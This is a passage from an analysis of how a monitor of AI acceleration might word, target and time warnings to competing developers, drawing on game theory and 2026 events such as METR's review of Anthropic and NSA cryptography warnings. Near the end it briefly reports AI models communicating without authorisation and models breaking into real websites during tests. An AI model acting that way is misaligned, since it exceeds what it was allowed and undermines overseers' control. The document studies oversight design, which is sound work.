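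Bengio and colleagues also projected future abilities from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which they said was doubling every seven months. The UN panel's report gives a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. Over five years, task length would grow about 380-fold at the first rate and about 8,400-fold at the second. A panel that prefers the longer, better-established trend will be slow to report an acceleration, even if none of its members are trying to reassure readers.

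### How old the evidence was

The February edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest material was about nine weeks old when it came out. That is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. Some of its evidence was much older, including a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient. By the time METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the report's newest evidence was almost a year old.

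*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why shorter updates began to appear between editions. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), notes that significant changes could occur within months and sometimes weeks. The updates came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Only the October update was about capabilities; *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) dealt with safeguards and risk management.

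The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Its members reached a "broad consensus", and none had to endorse every point. Perhaps as a result, the report describes acceleration in three ways. The summary calls progress "in some areas accelerating", an early chapter refers to measurements that "show accelerating AI capabilities", and a later one says that progress is "potentially accelerating". A chart beside that last phrase shows Epoch AI's capability index growing by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

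"Potentially" could mean that the panel doubted the measurement, or that it accepted the measurement but doubted that the faster pace would last. A developer would draw different conclusions from each reading. The same chapter lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" as long-term developments without defining long-term in years. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, with briefs on fast-moving issues in between.

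### One warning in three forms

Suppose the monitor in the running example wants to publish one sentence about whether acceleration has become dangerous. Unlike in the original example, its assessment could be any percentage.

| Form | If the assessment is 35% | If the assessment is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "There is a serious possibility that AI acceleration has become dangerous." | The same sentence |
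| Calibrated, Directive 203 | "It is unlikely (20–45%) that AI acceleration has become dangerous." | "It is likely (55–80%)…" or "very likely (80–95%)…" |
| Calibrated, IPCC | "It is about as likely as not (33–66%) that AI acceleration has become dangerous." | "It is likely (66–100%)…" |
| Numerical | "We put the probability that AI acceleration has become dangerous at 35%." | "We put the probability… at 80%." |

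A developer learns very little from the vague sentence. Kent's colleagues would have read it as anything from 20% to 80%, a range that includes every threshold in the example. A developer that wants to race can choose the low end, and its rival can predict that it will. The two-level alert was also vague, but unlike "serious possibility", it had a published rule.

Calibrated sentences let readers rule out some probabilities. When the assessment is 35%, a developer can tell from "unlikely (20–45%)" that the danger is below 50%, so it races even if it is sure that its rival will slow. "Unlikely" is accurate, but it may reassure a legislator even though 35% is above the level at which society would want both developers to slow. The IPCC's "about as likely as not" also covers 35% but sounds far more worrying. Its range includes the developer's 50% threshold, so the developer has to judge where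 in the range the assessment probably lies.

On the IPCC's scale, the monitor would publish an assessment of 80% as "likely (66–100%)". A developer reading that would know the danger is high enough to slow if it is sure its rival will slow too. It wouldn't know whether the danger reaches 75%, the level it needs if it expects its rival to race. If every value in the range is equally common, the average is 83% and both developers should slow, but each has to trust the other to make that calculation. The directive's "very likely (80–95%)" avoids this problem because its whole range is above 75%. However, an assessment of exactly 80% also fits the directive's "likely (55–80%)", so the monitor's choice between the two terms could determine whether the developers slow.

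The percentage is the least open to dispute, because a developer can compare it directly with its own threshold. It also conveys more detail than words do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 900,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters.

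A monitor that wants a word for the headline can print the percentage beside it. It could also set the boundaries between words at the probabilities where developers' decisions change. In the running example, these would be 30%, 50% and 75%, so that no word covered both a case for slowing and a case for racing. With real developers, the monitor would first have to find out where their decisions change.

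## Public announcements and confidential briefings

After choosing its wording, a monitor has to decide who will receive the assessment. A public announcement, unlike a confidential briefing, also shows each developer what its rivals have been told. In the running example, "alert" puts the danger at 53%. A developer's threshold for slowing falls steadily from 75% to 50% as it becomes surer that its rival will slow, so it has to be at least 88% sure of this before an alert leads it to slow too. An alert that leaves it less sure than that will not change what it does.

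### A hundred confirmations

Private messages can fail to produce joint action however many times the parties confirm them, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. With two developers, A and B, the game could run as follows:

1. The monitor tells only A whether the level is "alert" or "normal". Both are equally likely.
2. If it is "alert", A's computer automatically forwards the message to B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on.
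3. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. The exchange stops when one does.
4. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and then slows or races.

The computers send 100 messages on average before one disappears. Even so, in the only equilibrium both developers always race.

If B has received nothing, it is almost certain that the level is "normal", so it races. If A has heard "alert" but has no confirmation from B, either A's message got lost (a 1% chance) or B's confirmation did (0.99%), so A thinks it slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing. A will slow only if it is at least 88% sure that B will, so A races. If B has received one message but no answer to its confirmation, it has the same doubt about A and also races. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

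The numbered letters guaranteed joint slowing through a similar chain, but that chain began with a developer that was sure to slow rather than one that was sure to race.

Confirmations do not always ruin a private warning. The outcome depends on how dangerous a developer thinks acceleration is after it hears the warning.

| Estimated danger | After a public announcement | After a private warning with endless confirmations |
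|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both race | Both race |
| 50% to about 62.5% | Both may slow | Both race |
| About 62.5% to 75% | Both may slow | Both may slow |
| Above 75% | Both slow | Both slow if the first message arrives |

The developers would do better without the confirmations. If A's computer sent one message and B's was not set up to reply, A would be 99% sure that B had the alert, and both slowing would be an equilibrium. With confirmations, A's confidence drops to just under 50% when one that it expected fails to arrive. Both slowing is also an equilibrium if the monitor sends the alert directly to both developers, as long as both know that it does so and that its messages rarely get lost.

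Real companies would probably not reason through a hundred steps, and most people would treat twenty confirmations as enough, but the first steps are easy to follow. A developer that has passed on a warning and heard nothing back has good reason to wait. *Faulty Communication* found that the result holds under more realistic timing. It also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A monitor that briefed OpenAI and Google on Monday, then Google and Anthropic on Tuesday, could therefore leave all three unsure of one another.

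### What tailored messages can gain

A monitor that briefs developers separately can give each one the message most likely to persuade it. In 2019, Arieli and Babichenko worked out the best way to do this for listeners who don't care what the others do. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate their scheme with a seller and three buyers.

In an AI version, the monitor knows whether there is danger and wants as many developers as possible to slow down in either case. It warns all three developers whenever there is danger. They differ in how many false warnings they will put up with:

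- The trusting developer slows after a warning even if the monitor also warns it every time there is no danger.
- The cautious developer does so only if the monitor warns it in no more than half of the safe cases.
- The sceptical developer accepts a false warning in only one safe case in a thousand.

When there is no danger, the monitor warns only the trusting developer 50% of the time, the trusting and cautious developers 49.9% of the time, and all three 0.1% of the time. On average, 1.5 developers slow down. The monitor could issue a public warning that had to convince all three in only 0.1% of safe cases.

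This gain does little to help developers slow down together. It consists entirely of unnecessary slowdowns, and half the time the trusting developer slows down alone. A monitor that shared society's aims would not want this, and a developer would not agree to it if it cared what its rivals did.

The practical reasons for confidentiality are probably stronger. A company can show a monitor more evidence, including the kind METR had to redact, if its trade secrets stay safe and its rivals do not learn how to go faster.

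### Leaks and suspicion

Tailored messages can fail if one recipient tells the others what it received. Suppose the sceptical developer reveals that it received no warning. The other two know that the monitor warns everyone when there is danger, so they conclude that there is none and ignore their own warnings. In Haghtalab and colleagues' example, where the bad state is a worthless product rather than an absence of danger, one such leak cuts the sender's payoff in that state from about 0.9 to 0.002.

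Adding noise repairs the scheme. When there is danger, each developer gets a warning only half the time, so a missing warning no longer proves that all is well. The sender also issues false warnings a quarter as often. Its payoff in the bad state is then about 0.22 even after a leak. An advertiser might accept this, but a safety monitor could hardly justify withholding half of its true warnings.

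Joint slowing is among the problems where leaks do the most damage, because each additional developer that slows is worth more than the one before. For these problems, Haghtalab and colleagues can guarantee a quarter of the original payoff if the scheme must withstand one leak and an eighth if it must withstand two. In some cases, private messages lose all their advantage over public ones once the number of leaks approaches the logarithm of the number of listeners. That result concerns large groups, but for a handful of frontier developers it suggests a limit of one or two leaks.

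If only one randomly chosen listener will talk, the sender can keep about two thirds of its payoff by giving up on the most sceptical listener and never sending it a positive message. A monitor that wants developers to slow down together cannot do this, because the developer it gave up on would keep racing.

Confidentiality causes problems even if nobody leaks anything. A developer that knows its rival had a private briefing may suspect that the rival heard a milder assessment. People outside the briefings also cannot tell a careful monitor from one that is mistaken or too friendly with the companies.

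### When disclosure calms a race and when it tightens one

News about acceleration also shows developers where they stand in the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, models developers that can gain speed by giving up safety, at the risk of a disaster that would harm all of them. It compares three situations: nobody knows any developer's capability, each developer knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

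Publishing developers' capabilities can reduce competition or intensify it, depending on how large a gap it reveals. Developers that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of catching up and the one ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But they may cut corners to win if they discover they are close.

Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning. Using an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) found public information more dangerous. The GovAI study found that this is true only of highly decisive races, and that public knowledge makes everyone better off in less decisive ones.

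Some made-up numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the gap between two developers is equally likely to be wide or narrow, and that the risk of disaster is 10% if neither knows which. In a highly decisive race, disclosure might reduce the risk to 3% when the gap is wide and raise it to 25% when it is narrow, for an average of 14%. In a less decisive race, disclosure might raise the risk to only 12% when the gap is narrow. The average would then be 7.5%, so disclosure would help.

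A monitor that publishes an acceleration factor for one company also reveals information about the gap between that company and its competitors, and the effect on the gap depends on whether the company is ahead or behind. Suppose one developer leads another by six months of progress at the old pace. If only the follower accelerates by a factor of 2, it catches up in six months, whereas if only the leader does, its lead grows to a year over the same period.

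A finding of acceleration may also convince developers that the race is decisive, because a small lead in AI could grow by itself if AI does much of the research. Developers that believed this would be in the situation where public information is most dangerous in the model. The model covers knowledge of capabilities but not of methods, so it leaves out the risk that a company far behind responds to the announcement by automating its own research.

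This is a reason for a monitor to announce the probability that acceleration has become dangerous, and perhaps the pace of the whole industry, without saying which companies are gaining on others. Withholding that comparison would have limited benefit, because companies already publish test scores for the models they release. It would mostly protect information about unreleased models, which METR found very useful at Anthropic.

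The monitor should still watch the companies that are behind, because in all three situations, the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race is.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

A monitor can publish its verdict and keep the evidence confidential. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September against making this the norm. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, Cotra wrote, so the first need is for much more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should help to produce it and publish as much of it as they can, for three reasons:

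- **Companies can learn from one another.** They need enough detail to try a competitor's safety methods on their own models. Sharing it privately is difficult both legally and socially, so they learn mainly from what others publish.
- **Outside scientists can contribute.** They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but they gain much less than company employees do from going faster. They would probably push for a different balance between safety and speed.
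- **Readers can judge the investigators.** If investigators have to explain their evidence and methods, a company can less easily get away with choosing an overly friendly one.

Even in the running example, a developer's decision can depend on how competent it thinks the monitor is. Suppose the monitor announces 80% without presenting any evidence, and the developer would return to its prior of 29% if it thought the monitor incompetent. The developer must be at least 90% sure that the monitor is competent before its own estimate reaches 75%, the level at which it slows down regardless of what its rival does. If it is only 80% sure, its estimate is about 70%, and it will race if it expects its rival to race.

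The companies reply that details would help their competitors, and Anthropic gave the same reason for redacting METR's report. A report with enough detail for a competitor to copy a safety method may also let it copy a faster way of doing research.

The objection applies to some evidence much more than to the rest. Companies that are sincere about safety should want others to copy their methods for monitoring or aligning models. Capability scores and the dates of internal models show how fast a company is moving but reveal little about how it does so. An account of which bottleneck the company removed, and how, would reveal both its speed and its methods. A monitor could publish scores and dates by default and require a company to justify each redaction, while more readily accepting redactions of how the company removed a bottleneck.

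Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Cotra nonetheless thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone who had worked on them. METR's public report on Anthropic's acceleration fell well short of that standard.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

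AI companies gave the US government confidential warnings in the second half of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that progress was much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and some officials feared that China could steal it. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

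The request seems to have worked. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had kept such research on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. OpenAI's pause became public on 30 November. A day before Faisal's article, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

If Reuters is right, three competitors stopped the same line of research after private requests, whereas no developer publicly slowed down in the month after METR's report. This is the best evidence so far that confidential warnings can lead to restraint. But the companies gave up only a narrow area of research, and the requests came from a government that had already rejected or pulled back several models. They also stopped at different times, so they may not have been waiting for one another. To slow AI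 development as a whole, they would have to give up far more, and their decisions would depend much more on what their rivals did.

Outsiders meanwhile had to guess whether AI companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) noted speculation that they were, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, two of the companies confirmed that they were withholding such results.

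The official warnings on 2 December were hard to interpret. The NSA called the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found "a significant threat" and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. But a joint statement by the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

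Both statements can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. They also had different audiences. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the NSA was addressing the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks and wanted them to move quickly. The joint statement had to avoid frightening the public. But everyone could read both, and the NSA did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

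On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement to clear up the confusion. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. They had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, so their statement was not an independent check on the government's verdict.

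Secrecy is easier to defend for a cryptographic flaw than for AI acceleration. Describing the flaw gives attackers much of what they need, while defenders can replace the vulnerable encryption without knowing what is wrong with it. A bank that replaces its encryption is safer even if other banks wait. An AI developer that slows down, however, gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, so it needs to know how strong the evidence of acceleration is and whether its rivals believe it.

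Anthropic had also published such findings when the risk was low. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A monitor could likewise decide whether to publish each finding by asking whether publication would let someone do harm before others could protect themselves.

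Keeping a discovery secret may only delay others in making it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that testing cryptography makes it stronger. The companies cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The same may be true of ways to speed up AI research, if competitors are likely to find them anyway.

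VandeHei considered the government's approach smart and proactive, but compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a regime is too strict or too lenient, or whether it treats rival companies equally.

### Between public and confidential

A monitor can publish its verdict and put the sensitive evidence in a confidential annex. Everyone then hears the verdict at the same time, so each developer knows that its rivals have heard it too. The public part should give the probability of danger, list the kinds of evidence in the annex and name the people who have read it. METR's report on Anthropic came close to this, but it had no group of outside readers who could say whether the redacted evidence supported its conclusions.

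A small panel of cleared scientists with no stake in the companies could fill that gap. They would read the annex and publish one sentence on whether they agreed with the verdict, along with any dissent. In the running example, the panel would be useful if it raised a developer's confidence in the monitor from 80% to 90%.

The government would probably control who got access. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is already considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies. The agency would also see significant findings first, according to Faisal. Rules like these limit who can do the research, but a review panel needs clearances so that more people can check it. If officials chose only friendly readers, the panel would add little. Chinese developers would also have no reason to trust a panel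 of cleared Americans, so a slowdown that included China would need readers whom both governments accepted.

The monitor can also read a briefing to all the developers in one room, then publish the date and a list of those present. No developer would have to wait for a confirmation or wonder whether its rival had heard a milder version. Only the monitor should speak, because competitors that discuss their plans privately may violate antitrust law.

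Announcing a briefing can give away its contents. If the monitor in the running example held briefings only when it had an alert to deliver, anyone who saw the announcement would estimate the probability of danger at 53%. If it held one every quarter regardless of its findings, outsiders' estimate would stay at 29% after the announcement. The developers would still learn the exact figure at the briefing, and both would slow down if it were 80%. But legislators and the public would not know why the developers had slowed, and someone at the briefing might tell a reporter. The monitor should therefore have a public version ready before the briefing starts.

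## Publishing at once, on a schedule or after a delay

Once a monitor has a public version ready, it must choose when to release it. Timing, unlike wording, can let developers learn from the monitor's silence. If the monitor has promised to warn them on the day it finds dangerous acceleration, they can infer from a day without a warning that it has found none. If it has promised to warn them three months later, they can infer only that it had found none three months ago. If it has promised nothing, they learn nothing from its silence, and their own estimate of the danger can keep rising.

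### How long a warning can wait

Ely (2017) worked out in *Beeps* how long a sender can hold back news. In the paper's example, a worker stops to check her email once she thinks a message has probably arrived. Someone who wants her to keep working controls the beep that announces new messages.

In an AI version, dangerous acceleration begins at some unknown time, at a steady rate of 10% a month, and then continues. Observers react once they think it at least 50% likely to have begun. If they hear nothing and expect to hear nothing, their estimate after *t* months is

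1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

This reaches 50% when *t* = ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 months.

Suppose the monitor announces every start of dangerous acceleration, but always 6.9 months late. Observers who have heard nothing know that it had not begun 6.9 months ago. The chance that it has begun since then is 50%. Their estimate therefore rises to 50% over the first 6.9 months and stays there until the monitor speaks. If the delay were any longer, silence alone would make them react. (In the model, observers at exactly 50% do not react yet. A real monitor would need a slightly shorter delay.)

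| Announcement rule | Average time until observers react |
|---|---|
| No announcements | 6.9 months |
| Every start announced at once | 10 months |
| 80% of starts announced at once, the rest never | 10.3 months |
| Every start announced 6.9 months late | 16.9 months |

Ely proved that the fixed delay is the best rule for a sender who wants observers to do nothing for as long as possible. The delay can last at most 3.6 months if observers react at 30%, and 3.5 months if they react at 50% but think that danger begins at a rate of 20% a month. A monitor with several audiences would have to plan for the one most easily alarmed.

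If observers already put the danger at 60%, the sender has to speak immediately. Its best rule is to warn in one third of dangerous cases and otherwise stay silent, so that observers who hear no warning lower their estimate to 50%.

### When a monitor might want to wait

This theory suits a sender who benefits when people do not react, so it is a very poor fit for a monitor that wants developers to slow down. Developers would race through the first 6.9 months of every dangerous acceleration, when an immediate warning would let them slow down on the first day. Ely also considers the case where the dangerous state can end as well as begin. If danger is likely enough in the long run, the best rule in that case includes false all-clears, which no safety monitor could defend.

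A monitor might still prefer to wait if it expected the news to start a race. In the example, waiting would postpone that race by 6.9 months on average. But it would also keep the news from developers that would have slowed down and from governments that could have helped them. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the monitor expects the news to cause more racing than slowing.

Delay is easier to justify for methods. The kind of detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment should lose its value as rivals discover the same techniques. Instead of redacting sensitive evidence indefinitely, a monitor could publish its verdict at once and release the evidence a year later.

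A sender who wants inaction will also be tempted to break its own rule by staying silent for another week once the 6.9 months are up. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies a similar problem, in which an adviser wants a decision-maker to act later than she would like. If the adviser can commit to future disclosures, it does best by revealing everything at once after a delay. If it cannot commit and its bias is large, it reveals the information gradually. A company reporting on its own acceleration could be in that position.

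Commitment matters less in some other models. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) studied a single listener who decides when to stop, and found that a sender can generally keep its plan credible by giving the listener some information along the way. Chen and Liu (2026) found that the choice between gradual and one-shot disclosure can depend on the sender's attitude to risk, because the sender may have to accept a less predictable stopping time to get a better average one.

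### A promise to speak if developers waver

A monitor that wants joint slowing can use silence in another way. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) show in *Informational Puts* that a designer who can respond to what people do can get as much joint action in the worst equilibrium as in the best.

Their model has a very large number of identical players, who can each change their action only at random moments and who can all see how many others are acting. If the action is slowing, the policy works as follows:

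1. The monitor sets a target path for the number of developers that are slowing, assuming that each one slows at its first opportunity.
2. As long as developers keep to the path, the monitor publishes nothing.
3. If they fall too far behind, it publishes some more evidence. This will probably make the danger look slightly greater. There is a small chance that it will make the danger look a good deal smaller, but not so small that joint slowing becomes pointless.
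4. If they fall behind again, it publishes again.

The name comes from finance, where a put option insures its owner against a fall in price. Here the insurance is against other developers losing their nerve. The evidence usually makes AI look more dangerous, but it reassures each developer about its rivals.

A simplified version with the two developers from the running example shows why this works. Each slows at a danger estimate of 50% if it is sure that its rival will slow, and at 75% whatever its rival does. Suppose both estimate the danger at 74.8% and one considers racing. It knows that the monitor would then publish evidence that would probably raise the estimate above 75%, and its rival would slow. It therefore slows too, and the monitor does not have to publish anything. Since both developers now slow at 74.8%, the same argument applies at 74.6%, and so on down to just above 50%.

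At 60%, for example, a developer has to be at least 60% sure that its rival will slow. The monitor's evidence could have a 91% chance of raising the estimate by half a point and a 9% chance of lowering it by 5 points. The average stays at 60%, as Bayes' theorem requires, and the 91% chance exceeds the 60% that the developer needs.

The monitor does not need to bind itself in advance, because it would want to keep its promise when the time came. The evidence would probably bring developers back to slowing. Even after the unlucky result, the estimate would be 55%, and the monitor could make the same promise again. A promise to reveal the whole truth at the first sign of wavering would be less credible, because if there were no danger, revealing that would end slowing for good, and a monitor that wanted slowing to continue would be tempted to say nothing.

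Koh and colleagues add that cheap talk can achieve the same result if the starting estimate is high enough and developers do not ignore the monitor.

### Whether the promise would work on AI developers

The first obstacle is that, at the running example's prior of 29%, a developer would race even if it were sure its rival was slowing, so a promise of later evidence would have no effect. Koh and colleagues find that the designer then has to release precise information immediately, because its task gets harder as more players turn away from the preferred action. A monitor would therefore have to issue its alert before it could rely on silence.

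A monitor that offers informational puts would also need to hold back some evidence. After a two-level alert, developers estimate the danger at 53%, but only the monitor knows whether its assessment was 35% or 80%, and it can reveal part of this later. If it had published the exact figure, it would have no more information to promise until it investigated again, so informational puts are hard to combine with full and immediate disclosure.

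The evidence would have to come in implausibly small pieces, and no monitor could measure the danger that finely. When the estimate of the danger is 53%, a developer has to be 88% sure that its rival will slow. In the simplified version, the likely result can therefore raise that estimate by no more than 0.2 points, and the argument needs at least a dozen steps to get from 53% to 75%.

The theorem also requires a state in which slowing is best for a developer even if nobody else slows. In the running example, this is the state in which danger is certain, and an assessment of 80% is close enough to certainty. Real developers may have no such state. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front.

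Another requirement is that players change course at different times. Koh and colleagues allow these times to be frequent or rare, but if everyone could switch at any instant, they might all abandon the slowdown before the designer could respond. AI developers can move quickly. For example, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on one class of models fell by more than half within a week in August. The monitor would have to notice such a change within days, and the developers would have to be able to see it too.

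The small number of developers may be the most serious problem. With two developers, the first to waver is half the industry, whereas Koh and colleagues' main result is for a crowd so large that no individual matters. For *N* players, they show only that the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of *N*^(−1/9). At that rate, going from 2 players to 1,000 would at most halve the gap, and even this result is for large groups.

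A rougher promise might still help. Once a slowdown had begun, the monitor could promise to publish an interim assessment within a week if any developer appeared to be leaving it. This would lack the theorem's guarantee, but each developer would at least know that a rival's departure would lead to new evidence as well as more competition.

### Alerts before a step that developers cannot undo

A developer that resumes a training run can stop it again, but it cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. For irreversible steps, *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) proposes a simpler policy called a timely disaster alert. The paper's main examples are bank runs and sovereign debt crises.

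Suppose two AI developers are taking part in a slowdown and each could abandon it for good. Leaving at once is worth 1 to a developer. Staying is worth 2 if the slowdown holds and 0 if it collapses. A developer that waits and then leaves a collapsing slowdown gets 1 − *c*, where *c* is what it loses by waiting.

The monitor promises to make one announcement on a date in the near future. It will issue an alert if the slowdown cannot last, either because it never could or because the other developer has already left it. Otherwise, it will announce that there is no alert.

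A developer that waits for this date will stay if there is no alert, because if it had intended to leave in any case, it would have done better to leave on the first day. Waiting is also better than leaving at once if the developer loses little enough by waiting. If there is a 10% chance that the slowdown would survive even without the other developer, waiting has a 10% chance of gaining at least 1 and a 90% chance of losing at most *c*, so it is worthwhile if *c* is less than 0.1 / 0.9, or 11% of what leaving at once is worth. Under these conditions, the slowdown collapses only if it could not have survived anyway.

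The timing is essential. If the monitor announced at the outset that the slowdown could survive, both developers might still leave immediately, because each might expect the other to. If the monitor cares only about whether the slowdown survives, it does not need to commit to issuing the alert, because it has no reason to hide a collapse that it can no longer prevent.

Basak and Zhou extend the argument to developers that keep receiving new information. The monitor then has to schedule another alert soon after each time information arrives, and they offer this as a rationale for periodic bank stress tests. Their earlier paper, from 2020, showed that frequent disclosure is valuable when people cannot choose when to act, such as creditors whose loans fall due on different dates. Developers that have to decide in turn whether to begin a large training run would be in a similar position. One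 announcement might not convince the first developer that later ones would also hold back, so the monitor would need to publish again before each decision.

Neither policy can start a slowdown in every situation. Basak and Zhou warn that a disaster alert cannot persuade people to take an irreversible action such as investing. It can also fail if developers can return after leaving, because each could leave first and plan to return if there was no alert. If enough did so, they would trigger the alert themselves. Informational puts are designed for choices that people can revise.

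The 10% chance may also be too high for AI, since a single frontier developer could wreck a slowdown. Basak and Zhou show that the alert can sometimes work even on a developer that puts this chance at zero, if it thinks its rival may be less sure. But the wait would have to be short, because if the pace of progress has doubled, a developer that waits while its rival races falls behind twice as fast.

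### How old the news was in 2026

A delay hides an amount of progress equal to its length multiplied by the acceleration factor. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month delay hides what would have been six months of progress at the old pace. A delay of 6.9 months, the limit in Ely's example, would hide almost 14 months' worth.

Publication lags in 2026 ranged from a week to almost four months. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version it reviewed. Some of that time went into corrections, and METR also reviewed a revised version from 3 March. METR (2026) took longer to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, came out about nine weeks after its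 assessment window closed.

| Publication | Date of the evidence or report | Published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February | 12 March | 29 |
| METR's review of automated research, February report | February | 8 May | At least 69 |
| METR's report on four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 |
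| METR's review of misalignment, August report | 15 July | 20 October | 97 |
| METR's review of automated research, August report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | 29 October | 5 November | 7 |

Anthropic's August report also revealed a model that the public had not known about. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work. Since Anthropic's report covered the period to 15 July, they had presumably been using it for at least a month. The model mattered for acceleration in particular because, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thought a one-month gap would have seemed fine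 a year earlier but now seemed long.

Outside review delayed the section on automated research by another 83 days. During that time, readers had only Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Amodei called for slower progress 54 days before METR's review appeared. If progress were twice as fast as before, the full 113 days would contain more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

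Readers should also adjust a published probability for the age of the evidence. Suppose a monitor put the chance of dangerous acceleration at 35% on 15 July and published that figure 113 days later. If danger had not begun by 15 July and begins at a rate of 10% a month, as in Ely's example, there is a 31% chance that it began before publication. A reader should therefore put the danger at about 55%. A developer that relied on the 35% figure would race, but one that allowed for the delay would slow down if it were sure that its rival would too. An assessment of 5% would have risen to 34%, which is above the level at which society wants both developers to slow down.

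METR's assessment of acceleration shows that a monitor can publish quickly. According to Bot Mutiny's dates, it appeared a week after METR's access ended, even though Anthropic had the right to redact it. But the work began on 12 August, so the earliest evidence could have been twelve weeks old by publication. Evaluators with permanent access would not have to start each investigation from scratch, which would probably save more time than faster editing.

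### Fixed dates and triggers

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If each report's coverage ends a month before publication, an important change takes an average of two and a half to four months to reach the public. If AI progress doubled in speed, that delay would contain as much progress as five to eight months at the old pace.

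A rule that requires publication whenever a certain event occurs can be much faster than a schedule. Anthropic warned investors in early November that it was close to its acceleration threshold, a warning Cotra noted. On a schedule of three to six months, its next risk report would have been due in mid-November at the earliest.

Event-triggered disclosure works only if somebody notices the event and recognises its importance. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar cited OpenAI's own account of what led to the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI team had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter. The public did not learn of the incident until 21 July. Mowshowitz describes a lapse at Anthropic, whose models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic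 found out only when the news from OpenAI prompted it to look back.

A regular report can disclose problems that did not prompt an announcement. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A regular report disclosed the gap in August, four months after it ended.

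Missed events also make silence less reassuring. If danger begins at a rate of 10% a month and the monitor immediately announces every case, a developer that hears nothing can be sure there is no danger. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the developer should put the probability of danger at 29% after six months of silence and at 50% after 11 months. A monitor that relies on triggers should therefore publish an estimate of how often it would miss the events it is looking for.

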